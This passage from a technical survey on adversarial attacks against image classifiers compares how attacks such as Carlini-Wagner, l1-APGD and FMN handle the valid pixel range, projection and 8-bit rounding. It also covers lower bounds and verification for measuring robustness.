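$$x+\delta=\operatorname{clip}\Bigl(x-\sum_i\lambda_i g_i\Bigr),\qquad \lambda_i\ge0 .$$

There is now one multiplier for each lead. Sorting no longer gives their values, because the order in which pixels reach the limits of the valid range depends on all the multipliers together.

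Enlarging and clipping also stops being exact. If the three-pixel example has a second lead of 0.3 with gradient (0, 1, 0), the solution without the range is (−0.12, −0.3, −0.06), with multipliers 0.06 and 0.24. Enlarging it by 11% and clipping removes both leads, with a norm of 0.354. The exact solution within the range is (−0.1, −0.3, −0.1), with a norm of 0.332 and multipliers 0.1 and 0.2. Enlarging can't produce this solution because it scales both multipliers by the same factor, and here the first has to rise while the second falls.

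The feasibility test changes too. Each lead must pass the test with $M$ on its own, but this isn't sufficient, because two leads may require opposite changes to the same pixel. The solver must check whether all the conditions can hold together.

When Beerens and Higham ran Beuzeville and colleagues' iterative attack, they gave the whole problem to a general-purpose solver, with the perturbation and the ten new outputs as unknowns. This is practical for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, but a 224 by 224 colour image would add 301,056 range conditions. A solver that works on the multipliers avoids this, because it has only one unknown per lead. At each step, it computes the clipped image and the predicted leads from the current multipliers, then raises the multiplier of each lead that is still positive and lowers the others, but never below zero. With small enough adjustments, this converges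 to the exact solution if one exists.

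## Keeping pixels in range during iterative optimisation

An attack can take hundreds or thousands of small gradient steps instead of solving a linearised boundary problem, so no single step has to be accurate. But each step can push pixels out of range, and how the attack brings them back affects the size of the perturbation it finds.

Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack is a well-known example. It minimises

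$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\,f(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d ,$$

where $f$ is zero or negative exactly when the network outputs the target class. A binary search finds the smallest weight $c$ for which the attack succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues had used a solver that supports the pixel range directly. Many other optimisers don't, so Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to add the range.

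### Three treatments and how they fail

The first treatment clips the image after each step. This is simple, but it can interfere with momentum, a velocity that an optimiser builds up from past gradients, because clipping changes the pixel but not the stored velocity. Suppose an optimiser keeps 90% of its velocity at each step and adds a push of 0.01. If the push points downwards for a long time, the velocity settles at −0.1 and the pixel reaches 0. If the push then reverses, the velocity stays negative for six more steps, so clipping holds the pixel at 0 for those steps. Setting the velocity of clipped pixels to zero would remove the delay.

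The second treatment leaves the variables free and clips them inside the objective, so the attack minimises $f(\operatorname{clip}(x+\delta))$. This doesn't disturb the momentum, but the derivative of the clipped objective is zero with respect to any variable beyond the range. If a step takes a variable to 1.3, the network receives a 1, and small changes to the variable have no effect, so the gradient of $f$ won't move the variable back even if a darker pixel would help. In Carlini and Wagner's formula, the size term still pulls the variable back, but with no information from the classifier. If an implementation also clips the variable in the size term, that term stops pulling it back too.

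The third treatment writes each pixel value $z$ as a function of a free variable $v$:

$$z=\tfrac12(\tanh v+1).$$

Every $v$ gives a value between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can change $v$ freely, but pixels near the ends of the range move slowly. The derivative of $z$ with respect to $v$ is $2z(1-z)$, which is 0.5 in the middle of the range and 0.0078 at $z=1/255$. In plain gradient descent this factor enters twice, once in the gradient and once when the step in $v$ becomes a change in $z$. A pixel at 1/255 therefore moves about 4100 times more slowly than one in the middle. Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each variable, roughly cancels one of the two factors, so the pixel at 1/255 still moves about 64 times more slowly.

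A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite $v$. Carlini and Wagner slightly increase the factor ½ to avoid this, but as printed the change helps only pixels at 1. An implementation can instead start these pixels just inside the range. If a pixel starts at $z=5\cdot10^{-7}$ and Adam moves $v$ by 0.01 per step, the pixel takes about 500 steps to reach 0.01. This delay affects most pixels in an MNIST image.

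### Comparison across objective functions

Carlini and Wagner tested the three treatments with seven choices of $f$ on 1000 random MNIST cases. They ran 10,000 Adam steps for each of 20 weights. The table shows five of the seven choices, for randomly chosen target classes. "Lead" means the highest value among the other classes minus the target's value. Each entry is the average $\ell_2$ size of the successful perturbations, with the success rate where it is below 100%.

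| Objective $f$ | Tanh | Clip inside the objective | Clip after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| lead in scores, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| lead in scores, smoothed | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |
| cross-entropy loss | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| lead in probabilities, cut off at zero | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| target probability's distance below ½ | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |

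For the objectives that always succeed, clipping inside the objective gives perturbations 17% to 20% larger than tanh does, while clipping after each step gives perturbations 2% to 6% smaller. The momentum disturbed by clipping after each step therefore did no visible harm. But the runs lasted 10,000 steps, and Carlini and Wagner report that Adam usually came close to its final result within 1000, so every treatment had time to recover from delays. We can't tell from this comparison which treatment is best for a run of 100 steps.

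The sizes in the last two rows are not comparable, because an attack that succeeds on more cases probably also succeeds on harder ones. The success rates do show that the objective matters more than the treatment. With these two objectives, no single weight $c$ suits the whole search, because the softmax is nearly flat at the image and much steeper near the boundary. For the last objective, the average weight was about a million, which is so large that the perturbation's size has practically no effect on the attack once the gradient grows.

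Carlini and Wagner's final $\ell_2$ attack uses a tanh change of variables to keep pixels in range, and a loss based on the gap between the target class's score and the highest other score. Their results would have supported clipping the pixels after each step equally well.

### Projecting onto an $\ell_1$ budget

How an attack handles the pixel range matters more under a fixed $\ell_1$ budget, a case Croce and Hein studied in *Mind the box*. A PGD attack takes a gradient step and then projects the result onto the allowed set, which here contains the perturbations that have an $\ell_1$ norm of at most $\varepsilon$ and keep every pixel in range. Two earlier PGD attacks instead projected onto the $\ell_1$ ball, the set of all perturbations within the budget, and then clipped to the pixel range. This always gives an allowed perturbation, but it may not be the one nearest to the result of the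 gradient step.

In the three-pixel example, the image is (0.1, 0.5, 0.5), the margin is 0.6 and the margin's gradient is (2, 1, 1). Suppose the budget is 0.5, the size of the smallest valid $\ell_1$ perturbation that reaches the boundary. A gradient step gives the change (−0.6, −0.3, −0.2), which exceeds this budget.

| Method | Perturbation | $\ell_1$ norm | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| project onto the ball, then clip | (−0.1, −0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
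| clip, then project onto the ball | (−0.067, −0.267, −0.167) | 0.5 | 0.033 |
| project onto the intersection | (−0.1, −0.25, −0.15) | 0.5 | 0 |

Projecting onto the $\ell_1$ ball reduces every change by the same amount, here 0.2, and gives (−0.4, −0.1, 0). This assigns four fifths of the budget to the first pixel, which can move by only 0.1. Clipping then reduces that pixel's change to 0.1, so the attack uses only 40% of its budget. Clipping before projecting works better here, but the result is still not the nearest allowed point.

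*Mind the box* proves that projecting and then clipping never gives a larger $\ell_1$ norm than the exact projection. Under weak conditions, the norm is strictly smaller if the projection onto the ball leaves the pixel range. Croce and Hein describe this as hiding part of the allowed set from the attack, although every allowed point remains reachable because neither operation changes a point that is already allowed. The effect is that the attack tends not to reach points that use the whole budget. In simulations with random images and gradients, projecting and then clipping left steps that changed fewer than 50 values far inside the ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface.

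### The exact projection

Let $v_k$ now be the proposed change to value $k$, and $r_k$ its room in that direction. The exact projection keeps the sign of each change and sets its size to

$$a_k=\min\bigl\{\max\{\lvert v_k\rvert-\lambda,\,0\},\ r_k\bigr\}.$$

If the clipped change already fits the budget, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is the value that makes the sizes add up to $\varepsilon$. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.05. The sum decreases piecewise linearly as $\lambda$ rises, with breakpoints at $\lvert v_k\rvert$ and $\lvert v_k\rvert-r_k$. Sorting these $2d$ breakpoints gives $\lambda$ in $O(d\log d)$ time, the same order as a standard projection onto the ball alone.

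*Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had already derived this solution, using bisection to find $\lambda$. The paper defines the sign function as 0 for negative numbers instead of −1, so code that followed this definition could never darken a pixel.

They also give the exact projection for $\ell_2$, which is to divide the whole change by $1+\lambda$ and then clip it, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the clipped change fits the budget. Rauber and Bethge solve the same equation by sorting, so their method also computes the $\ell_2$ projection. For $\ell_\infty$, the budget and the range each limit every pixel value separately, so clipping to both limits is exact in either order.

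### The steepest step and ℓ1-APGD

The steepest step within an $\ell_1$ budget and the pixel range has the same form as the exact $\ell_1$ minimum-norm solution, except that it stops when the budget runs out instead of when the margin reaches zero. The proposition in *Mind the box* reverses the order of the gradients, but its proof uses the correct order.

If pixel values are uniform between 0 and 1, so are their rooms $U_1,U_2,\dots$, and the number of changed values, $N$, satisfies

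$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\sum_{m=1}^{d}P\left(U_1+\dots+U_{m-1}\le\varepsilon\right)\ \ge\ \frac{\lfloor 3\varepsilon\rfloor+1}{2}.$$

At a budget of 12, the lower bound is 18.5 and the exact figure is 24.67. The exact figure is slightly more than 24, the budget divided by the average room, because the last value usually has more room than the remaining budget can fill.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, so an attack that changes about 25 of them per step would progress slowly. Croce and Hein's attack, $\ell_1$-APGD, therefore begins with steps that change 20% of the values. It reviews its settings after every 4% of its iterations:

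1. It sets the number of values to change per step to two thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation so far.

2. If this number has fallen by no more than 5% since the last review, it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the budget.

3. Otherwise, it resets the step size to the whole budget and restarts from the best point.

The full version runs the first 30% of its iterations with three times the budget and the next 30% with twice the budget. It then projects the result onto the real budget and continues. Towards the end, the steps change about 24 values on average, which is close to the theoretical number, although nothing in the algorithm enforces this.

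### Results at a radius of 12

Croce and Hein ran each attack for 100 iterations on 1000 CIFAR-10 test images. SLIDE, one of the two earlier PGD attacks, changes 1% of the values in each step by default, and they also tried four other fixed percentages. The table shows robust accuracy for five of the twelve networks. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Norms used in adversarial training | SLIDE, 1% | SLIDE, best of five percentages | $\ell_1$-APGD |
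|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$, with $\ell_1$-APGD | 66.6 | 64.4 | 61.3 |
| $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ | 53.2 | 51.7 | 49.7 |
| $\ell_2$ (PreAct ResNet-18) | 32.3 | 32.3 | 27.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ (WideResNet-28-10) | 19.7 | 19.7 | 13.1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ (ResNet-50) | 14.2 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

$\ell_1$-APGD gave lower robust accuracy than SLIDE on eleven of the twelve networks, by 5.6 percentage points on average. Choosing SLIDE's best percentage separately for each network would have narrowed this gap by only 0.5 points. The twelfth network has misleading gradients, and a random search that doesn't use gradients beat both attacks on it.

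The exact projection alone probably explains only a small part of the gap. *Mind the box* tests it on two networks and shows the results only as curves. The projection slightly improved SLIDE and the other earlier attack, but it helped $\ell_1$-APGD much more, perhaps because of the step size. Each step starts from a valid image, so clipping can remove at most the length of the latest step. SLIDE's steps have an $\ell_1$ norm of 3.06, while those of $\ell_1$-APGD start at 12. The large steps therefore depend on the exact projection, and the gains from the two are not additive. The rest of the gain comes from the adaptive step size and sparsity and from the early phases with larger budgets, whose effects Croce and Hein did not fully separate.

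### Overestimated robustness and failed training

Several published networks were less robust than their papers had reported. Croce and Hein combined $\ell_1$-APGD, FAB and the random search into an $\ell_1$ version of AutoAttack. The third column is for a combination of five other attacks, with more than twice the total computation.

| Network | Reported | Five other attacks | $\ell_1$-AutoAttack |
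|---|---|---|---|
| trained with generated noise, for several norms | 55.0 | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| trained on the average over three norms | 54.0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| trained on the worst of three norms | 53.0 | 46.8 | 46.5 |
| contrastive training with momentum | 59.6 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| self-supervised contrastive training (retrained copy) | 81.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

The last two reported figures were wrong by more than 50 percentage points. The treatment of the pixel range can't be the main cause of these errors, because the five other attacks found almost the same robust accuracy as $\ell_1$-AutoAttack. The original evaluations were also too weak in other ways.

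A weak attack also causes problems in adversarial training. An earlier group had trained a CIFAR-10 network with $\ell_1$ PGD and found that its robust accuracy was below 8% at a budget of 12. Croce and Hein reproduced the failure with ten-step SLIDE. After about 4000 training iterations, robust accuracy under $\ell_1$-APGD dropped close to zero, while the network stayed robust to SLIDE. This is catastrophic overfitting with a ten-step attack instead of a one-step one.

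Changing 5% of the values per SLIDE step instead of 1% prevented the collapse, but the final robust accuracy was only about 50%. Training with ten steps of $\ell_1$-APGD gave 59.7% against the five other attacks, 7.9 points above the next best network. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's perturbations all have similar sparsity, so training never covers the rest of the allowed set. The 5% experiment supports this hypothesis, but they did not train with SLIDE using the exact projection, so the role of the pixel range in the failure remains unknown.

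### Why $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks lose less

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 12 for $\ell_1$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$. An $\ell_1$ budget of 12 would allow a single value to change by 12, although the pixel range allows at most 1. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 limits any single change to 0.5, or each change to 0.009 if they are spread evenly over the image. Under $\ell_\infty$, the usual clipping is exact.

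In the $\ell_2$ case, scaling a step to the budget and then clipping it can still leave part of the budget unused. Suppose the budget in the three-pixel example is an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.3, and the proposed step is (−0.8, −0.4, −0.4). Scaling and then clipping gives (−0.1, −0.12, −0.12), with norm 0.2, while the exact projection gives (−0.1, −0.2, −0.2), with the full norm of 0.3. The difference is large because the proposed step is more than three times the budget. With steps of a tenth of the budget, clipping could remove at most a tenth of the budget at a time, even from an image with a black background.

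### Fast Minimum-Norm

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) adapts PGD to the minimum-norm problem by changing the budget at every step. Its attack, FMN, repeats the following steps.

1. Compute the margin $m$ and its gradient $w$ at the current point.

2. Update the budget $\varepsilon$. Before the first success, set it to the current perturbation's size plus the linear distance $m/\lVert w\rVert_q$. After that, reduce it by a fraction $\gamma$ if the network misclassifies the current point, and raise it by the same fraction if it doesn't. When reducing it, never leave it above the size of the best perturbation so far.

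3. Move against the gradient by a set $\ell_2$ length.

4. Project the perturbation onto the ball of size $\varepsilon$, then clip the image to the pixel range.

During the run, $\gamma$ shrinks to 0.0001 and the step length to 0.00001. FMN returns the smallest successful perturbation, measured after clipping.

Step 4 projects and then clips, which is the inexact order, but this does less harm here than under a fixed budget. Like the exact projection, it reduces all changes by some $\lambda$ and cuts them off at the ends of the range. Only the value of $\lambda$ differs, and a larger budget corrects it. In the three-pixel example, projecting onto a ball of size 0.95 and then clipping gives (−0.1, −0.25, −0.15), the exact solution for a budget of 0.5. FMN can reach this point by raising its budget, and would correctly record a size of 0.5.

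The order can still slow the attack. After that success, FMN would cut the budget from 0.95 to 0.5, and the next projection might again leave part of the budget unused. This should matter less as the steps shrink, because less of the perturbation then falls outside the valid range. Pintor and colleagues did not compare the two projections.

FAB solves the linearised problem exactly at every step, with the pixel range as a constraint. In a comparison of FMN with FAB, each attack made at least 1000 forward passes per run, and its best result for each image was kept from several settings. The table shows median perturbation sizes on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

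| Network | FAB, $\ell_1$ | FMN, $\ell_1$ | FAB, $\ell_2$ | FMN, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$-trained | 4.79 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| $\ell_\infty$-trained, with extra data | 5.17 | 3.43 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| $\ell_2$-trained | 8.79 | 8.26 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

FMN has its largest advantage under $\ell_1$, where it handles the pixel range least accurately. On the first network, FMN took about a third as long per forward pass as FAB under $\ell_1$, mainly because FMN's projection is simpler and it doesn't need a gradient for every class.

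### Minimum-norm attacks since 2024

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) made FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable, and used an automatic search to tune them for each network. It starts with an unlimited budget, so at first only the pixel range limits the perturbation. It still projects and then clips after the optimiser's step, so an optimiser with momentum brings back the problem that Carlini and Wagner described, in which the stored velocity keeps pointing out of range after clipping has moved the pixel back.

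Scionis and colleagues combined FMN's changing budget with APGD in an attack called APGD-min. It scales its step size with the budget and periodically returns to the best adversarial example. For $\ell_1$ it keeps the exact projection and the adaptive sparsity of $\ell_1$-APGD, and it uses no momentum.

They then let a greedy algorithm divide a limited number of forward and backward passes among many minimum-norm attacks. Out of 4000 passes per norm, APGD-min received 2900 for $\ell_1$, 1600 for $\ell_2$ and 3200 for $\ell_\infty$. APGD-min must have strengths besides the exact projection, because its share is largest for $\ell_\infty$, where plain clipping is already exact. Its $\ell_1$ share alone therefore does not show that the exact projection helps. FMN received 300 passes for $\ell_1$ and 800 for $\ell_\infty$, so its perturbations still added something that the other attacks missed.

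In their experiments with an extra limit on each pixel value, Shirian and colleagues put an exact projection inside FMN. Clipping to this limit only at the end, instead of projecting at every step, lowered FMN's success rate by 88 percentage points but $\ell_1$-APGD's by only 45. The drop is probably larger for FMN because it stops just past the decision boundary, so clipping away almost any of the perturbation undoes the attack. $\ell_1$-APGD uses its whole budget to raise the loss, which often leaves some margin.

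Their results also show how far an $\ell_1$ search can fall short even when it handles the pixel range exactly. On an ImageNet vision transformer, $\ell_1$-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images with only the ordinary pixel range and on 78.8% with a limit of 32/255 per value. The tighter limit only removes candidates, which could not have helped a perfect search, so it must have made good perturbations easier to find.

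### Choosing a treatment

The best treatment depends mainly on the norm if the attack has a budget, and on the optimiser if it doesn't.

| Attack | Treatment |
|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ budget | clip to the budget and the range after each step |
| $\ell_2$ budget | scale and clip together; with short steps, projecting and then clipping is usually close enough |
| $\ell_1$ budget, fixed | exact projection onto the intersection, with adaptive sparsity |
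| $\ell_1$ budget, changing | exact projection; projecting and then clipping is acceptable if the steps shrink to almost nothing |
| no budget, thousands of Adam steps | clip after each step, or tanh |
| no budget, short run with momentum | clip after each step and reset the velocity of clipped values |
| an optimiser that allows no changes between steps | tanh, with extra steps if many pixels start at 0 or 1 |

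Clipping inside the objective is hard to recommend because it gave the largest perturbations with every objective for which the attack always succeeded. There is rarely a reason to avoid the exact projections, since they need only a sort or a bisection, which takes little time compared with running a large network.

A simple check for an existing attack that projects and then clips is to compare, at each step, the norm after clipping with the norm that the exact projection would give. In the three-pixel $\ell_1$ example, these are 0.2 and 0.5. If the two differ by more than a few per cent on images where the attack fails, the attack may be failing because it leaves part of its budget unused, and it is worth rerunning with the exact projection.

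## Checking a finished perturbation

If a network misclassifies a valid image, that image's distance from the original is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, regardless of how the attack found the image. The checks therefore need only the original image, the finished image and the real network, not the attack's own records.

1. Clip the finished image to the valid range and run the network on it in test mode. If the decision is the same as for the original image, clipping or the linear approximation has spoiled the perturbation, and it gives no bound.

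2. Subtract the original image from the clipped one and compute the norm of the difference. If it differs from the norm that the attack reports, the attack probably measured the perturbation before clipping or on another scale.

3. Convert both images back to pixel values between 0 and 1. If the original no longer matches its file, or the finished image has values outside this interval, the code has the wrong range for the network's input normalisation.

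4. Round the image to whole numbers from 0 to 255, save it in a lossless format, load it again, and repeat the first two checks. If the decision reverts, the perturbation works only in floating-point numbers.

5. Compare the norm with a proven lower bound, if one exists, and with the results of other attacks. A much smaller result from another attack means that this one missed a better perturbation. A norm below a proven bound means that the attack, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

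### The range after normalisation

Networks expect their inputs on different scales. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) lists inputs between 0 and 1, between −1 and 1, and between −3 and 3. Some networks also scale each colour channel separately. For many ImageNet networks, the code subtracts 0.485 from each red value and divides by 0.229, so the valid range for red becomes −2.12 to 2.25.

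An attack that clips these normalised values to the interval from 0 to 1 raises red pixel values below 0.485 to 0.485 and lowers those above 0.714 to 0.714. The image loses most of its contrast, and the norm of the change is very large. Mistakenly measuring distances on the normalised scale is harder to notice, because the image still looks normal. Those distances are about 4.4 times as large as in pixel values, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. A budget of 8/255 on that scale allows red values to change by only 1.8/255.

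The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the network, as Kim (2020) tells users of the *Torchattacks* library to do. The attack then works on values between 0 and 1 throughout, so its gradients, clipping and norms all use the same scale.

### Why rounding can undo a perturbation

Attacks usually treat pixel values as continuous, but an 8-bit file holds only whole numbers. In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) looked at 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two 2019 computer-vision conferences and found that 88% produced arrays that were not digital images.

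Whether rounding matters depends on the purpose of the measurement. The unrounded distance is a legitimate measurement of the network as a mathematical function, but someone who uploads a picture to a website controls only the file. Bonnet and colleagues argue that if an attacker could feed any floating-point number into the network, there would be no reason to keep the values between 0 and 1 either.

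The original image has whole pixel values, so rounding the perturbed image is the same as rounding the perturbation, and every change smaller than half a level disappears. The table shows the consequences for an $\ell_2$ step along the gradient, assuming the changes follow a bell curve and the margin is linear.

| Root-mean-square change, in gray levels | Values that still change after rounding | Predicted drop in margin that remains |
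|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | almost none |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 99% |

DeepFool's first step on ordinary ImageNet classifiers is typically 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels per pixel value, so rounding would restore the original image almost exactly. Rounding preserves more of the perturbation if the gradient is concentrated in a few values. On CIFAR-10, FAB's average $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.21 for a standard network is about one gray level per pixel value, and rounding removes hardly any of the predicted drop.

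Larger perturbations can still fail after rounding, because a minimum-norm attack stops just across the boundary. When most changes exceed half a level, the rounding errors behave like random noise. On a 224 by 224 colour image, this noise has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.44, but it is almost at right angles to the gradient, so it typically changes the margin only as much as a step of 0.0011 along the gradient would. If a perturbation ends exactly on the boundary, this is enough to undo it about half the time. Going 0.0034 past the boundary, three times the typical effect, would protect nearly all such perturbations.

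### Rounding without losing the attack

Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem first and then round each value to the nearest whole number. If rounding undoes the attack, they search the neighbouring 8-bit images greedily, changing one pixel value at a time. They report that this search never failed, and all their success rates, including the 100% on networks trained with defensive distillation, are for rounded images. Earlier attacks could ignore rounding. A fast gradient sign step of 0.1, for example, changes each value by about 25 levels, so rounding rarely affects its success.

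Bonnet and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on 1000 ImageNet images. Against a ResNet-18, plain rounding cancelled every fast gradient sign step below half a level. It enlarged steps between half a level and one level to a full level, and at that size almost all images fooled the network. Rounding also ruined PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack because their perturbations were small.

They also saved PGD's results for four photographs as PNG files, once for an ordinary ResNet-50 and once for an adversarially trained one. Only one of the eight files still fooled its network. These photographs were among those that needed the largest perturbations on the robust network, so this result doesn't estimate the success rate for typical images. The three failures on the robust network can't be due to changes too small to survive rounding, because the distortion was visible. PGD had probably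 stopped too close to the decision boundary.

All eight images fooled the networks when Bonnet and colleagues chose the direction of rounding for each value separately. If the attack changes value $k$ by $u_k$ levels, their method chooses a whole-number change $e_k$, either just below or just above $u_k$, that minimises

$$e_k^2+\lambda\, g_k e_k .$$

$g_k$ is the derivative of a loss at the perturbed image. The loss is the probability of the true class minus that of the rival, so it is negative when the attack succeeds. With $\lambda=0$, each value moves towards the original image, which gives the smallest norm. A very large $\lambda$ instead moves each value in the direction that lowers the loss. A binary search finds the smallest $\lambda$ at which the real network still makes the error. This took at most 18 runs on these images.

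The method uses the linear approximation only to rank the pixel values. Bonnet and colleagues found that the approximation often predicted the loss of the two ordinary networks poorly, so the search uses the real loss. Directed rounding only slightly lowered the success rates of PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack at each distance, and it raised those of the fast gradient sign method. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the sign method needed a step of more than one gray level to succeed on 90% of images without rounding, but passed 90% at half a gray level with directed rounding.

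Rounding can also increase the norm. Under the bell-curve assumption, if an unrounded perturbation has a norm of 0.1 gray levels, the smallest whole-level perturbation with the same predicted effect has a norm of about 0.2. It changes about 4% of the values by one full level and leaves the rest unchanged. The distance to the nearest adversarial 8-bit image can therefore be well above the continuous minimum, and a report should not present one as the other.

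The method used to convert pixel values to whole numbers also affects the size of the perturbation. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares rounding up, truncating and rounding to the nearest whole number. Truncation drops everything after the decimal point, so a decrease of 0.01 levels becomes a full level while an increase of 0.99 disappears. If an attack lowers half of the values by small amounts, truncation produces a root-mean-square change of about 0.7 gray levels, however small the original perturbation was. The image may still fool the network, but its perturbation norm can be several times the recorded value.

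Zhu and colleagues studied images that an attacker makes with one network and saves to fool another. In tests with ten models and fourteen attacks, using gradients to choose the rounding direction preserved the attacks better than any of the three standard conversions.

Rounding once at the end, with the direction chosen by gradient, is a safer default than rounding inside the attack. DDN, an $\ell_2$ attack that adapts its budget as FMN does, has a version that rounds after every step. When Bonnet and colleagues gave each attack 100 gradients per image, this version did worse than PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack with directed rounding. Their explanation is that rounding disturbs DDN's control of the perturbation size.

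### Lower bounds from the steepest gradient

Even a valid, rounded perturbation may be much larger than necessary. A proven lower bound on the size of any perturbation that changes the predicted class limits the possible excess. For a single rival class with margin $m$, Hein and Andriushchenko proved a bound equal to the smaller of $R$ and $m/G(R)$, where $G(R)$ is the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient within distance $R$ of the image.

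Any $R$ gives a valid bound, so we can choose the one that guarantees the largest distance. The guarantee cannot exceed $R$, but increasing $R$ can include steeper gradients, which weaken the bound. In the earlier example with a margin of 1, a gradient of norm 10 and a Lipschitz constant of 40 for the gradient, $G(R)$ is at most $10+40R$. The limits $R$ and $1/(10+40R)$ are equal at $R=0.077$, which is the guaranteed distance. The true distance can be as short as 0.085, while the linear estimate is 0.1.

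The valid range can tighten the bound. If the original and perturbed images are both valid, so is every image on the straight line between them, so gradients at invalid images have no influence. Hein and Andriushchenko note that the maximum can therefore be taken over only the part of the ball inside the range. Suppose a single pixel is at 0.02, the margin is 1, and the slope is 10 at every valid value but rises quickly to 20 below zero. The guarantee is 0.1 if the range is taken into account, but only 0.05 if it is ignored, because a ball of radius 0.05 extends below zero and includes the steeper slope.

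Restricting the ball to the valid pixel range does not capture the whole effect of the range. In the three-pixel example with a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the $\ell_2$ bound stays at 0.245 even though the nearest valid point on the decision boundary is 0.30 away.

For a network with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko bound $G(R)$ by limiting the slope of each unit. If unit $r$ has input weights $v_r$ and an activation whose slope $\sigma'$ never decreases, its slope at any point within an $\ell_2$ distance $R$ of $x$ lies between

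$$\sigma'(v_r\cdot x-R\lVert v_r\rVert_2)\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma'(v_r\cdot x+R\lVert v_r\rVert_2).$$

Together, these limits bound the whole gradient. The theorem assumes a continuous gradient, so a smooth approximation replaces ReLU. The local limits on the gradient were up to eight times smaller than limits that hold for all inputs, so the guaranteed distances were correspondingly longer. The same technique works for deeper networks in principle, but the computation grows rapidly with each layer.

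Sampling gradients near the image cannot guarantee a lower bound on the distance. The steepest sampled gradient may be less steep than the true maximum, which can make the computed bound larger than the real distance.

### Exact minima and verification

For small ReLU networks, a solver can find the true minimum. Integer programming describes each unit with a variable $a$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's input $z$ always lies between $l<0$ and $h>0$, its output $y=\max\{0,z\}$ satisfies

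$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le h\,a,\qquad y\le z-l(1-a).$$

With $a=1$ these conditions force $y=z$, and with $a=0$ they force $y=0$. They are all linear, and so are the pixel range and the requirement that a rival's score be at least as high as the current class's. For $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, the size of the perturbation is also linear after a standard reformulation. Including the valid range therefore adds little difficulty. The problem gets much harder as the number of units grows, because 50 units that could each be on or off already allow about $10^{15}$ combinations. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the computation still becomes impractical for large networks.

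A verifier checks only whether any adversarial example exists within a given distance. Running it at different distances gives a range for the minimum, from the largest distance it can certify as free of adversarial examples to the size of the smallest perturbation that works. If the verifier certifies 0.05 and an attack succeeds at 0.08, the attack's result is at most 60% larger than the minimum. The gap of 6.6% to 13% measured for Carlini and Wagner's attack comes from small networks on which a verifier could determine the minimum.

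Verifying larger distances is hard even on MNIST. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks that differed only in their random seeds. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image. This verifier, which won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2025, computes linear bounds on the network's outputs and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases.

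| $\ell_\infty$ distance | Average share of images certified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

All ten networks were about 99.4% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. A comparison of two training methods with one network each could therefore reflect the random seed rather than the methods. The certified distances are also much smaller than the average of 0.066 that FAB needed on Croce and Hein's standard MNIST network. Because the networks differ, this comparison doesn't measure the gap between an attack's result and the true minimum, but it shows how far apart the lower and upper bounds on that minimum can be.

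An image without a certificate may still be robust, because the verifier may have run out of time. Le and Cao's definition of robustness also covers inputs outside the pixel range, so a certificate remains correct for valid images, including 8-bit ones, but may be harder to obtain than necessary when the background is black.

Certificates can also be wrong. Le and Cao cite a benchmark built around floating-point errors on which verifiers gave incorrect verdicts 3% of the time. If an attack finds a valid perturbation inside a certified distance, the evaluator should rerun the network on the saved image before trusting either result.

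### The same attack in different libraries

Where no exact answer exists, an evaluator depends on the attack, and its name is a poor guide to its strength. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations from six libraries and from the attacks' original authors. The best results found for each image set the 100% mark. If $\rho$ is the classifier's accuracy on unperturbed images, $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the best results fool the classifier on every image, and $A$ is the area under the curve of robust accuracy up to $\varepsilon_0$, the score is

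$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}}.$$

Suppose a classifier gets two test images right and the best known distances for them are 0.2 and 0.4. An attack that finds distances of 0.3 and 0.4 scores 50%, even though its average distance is only 17% too large, because the score is not a ratio of distances.

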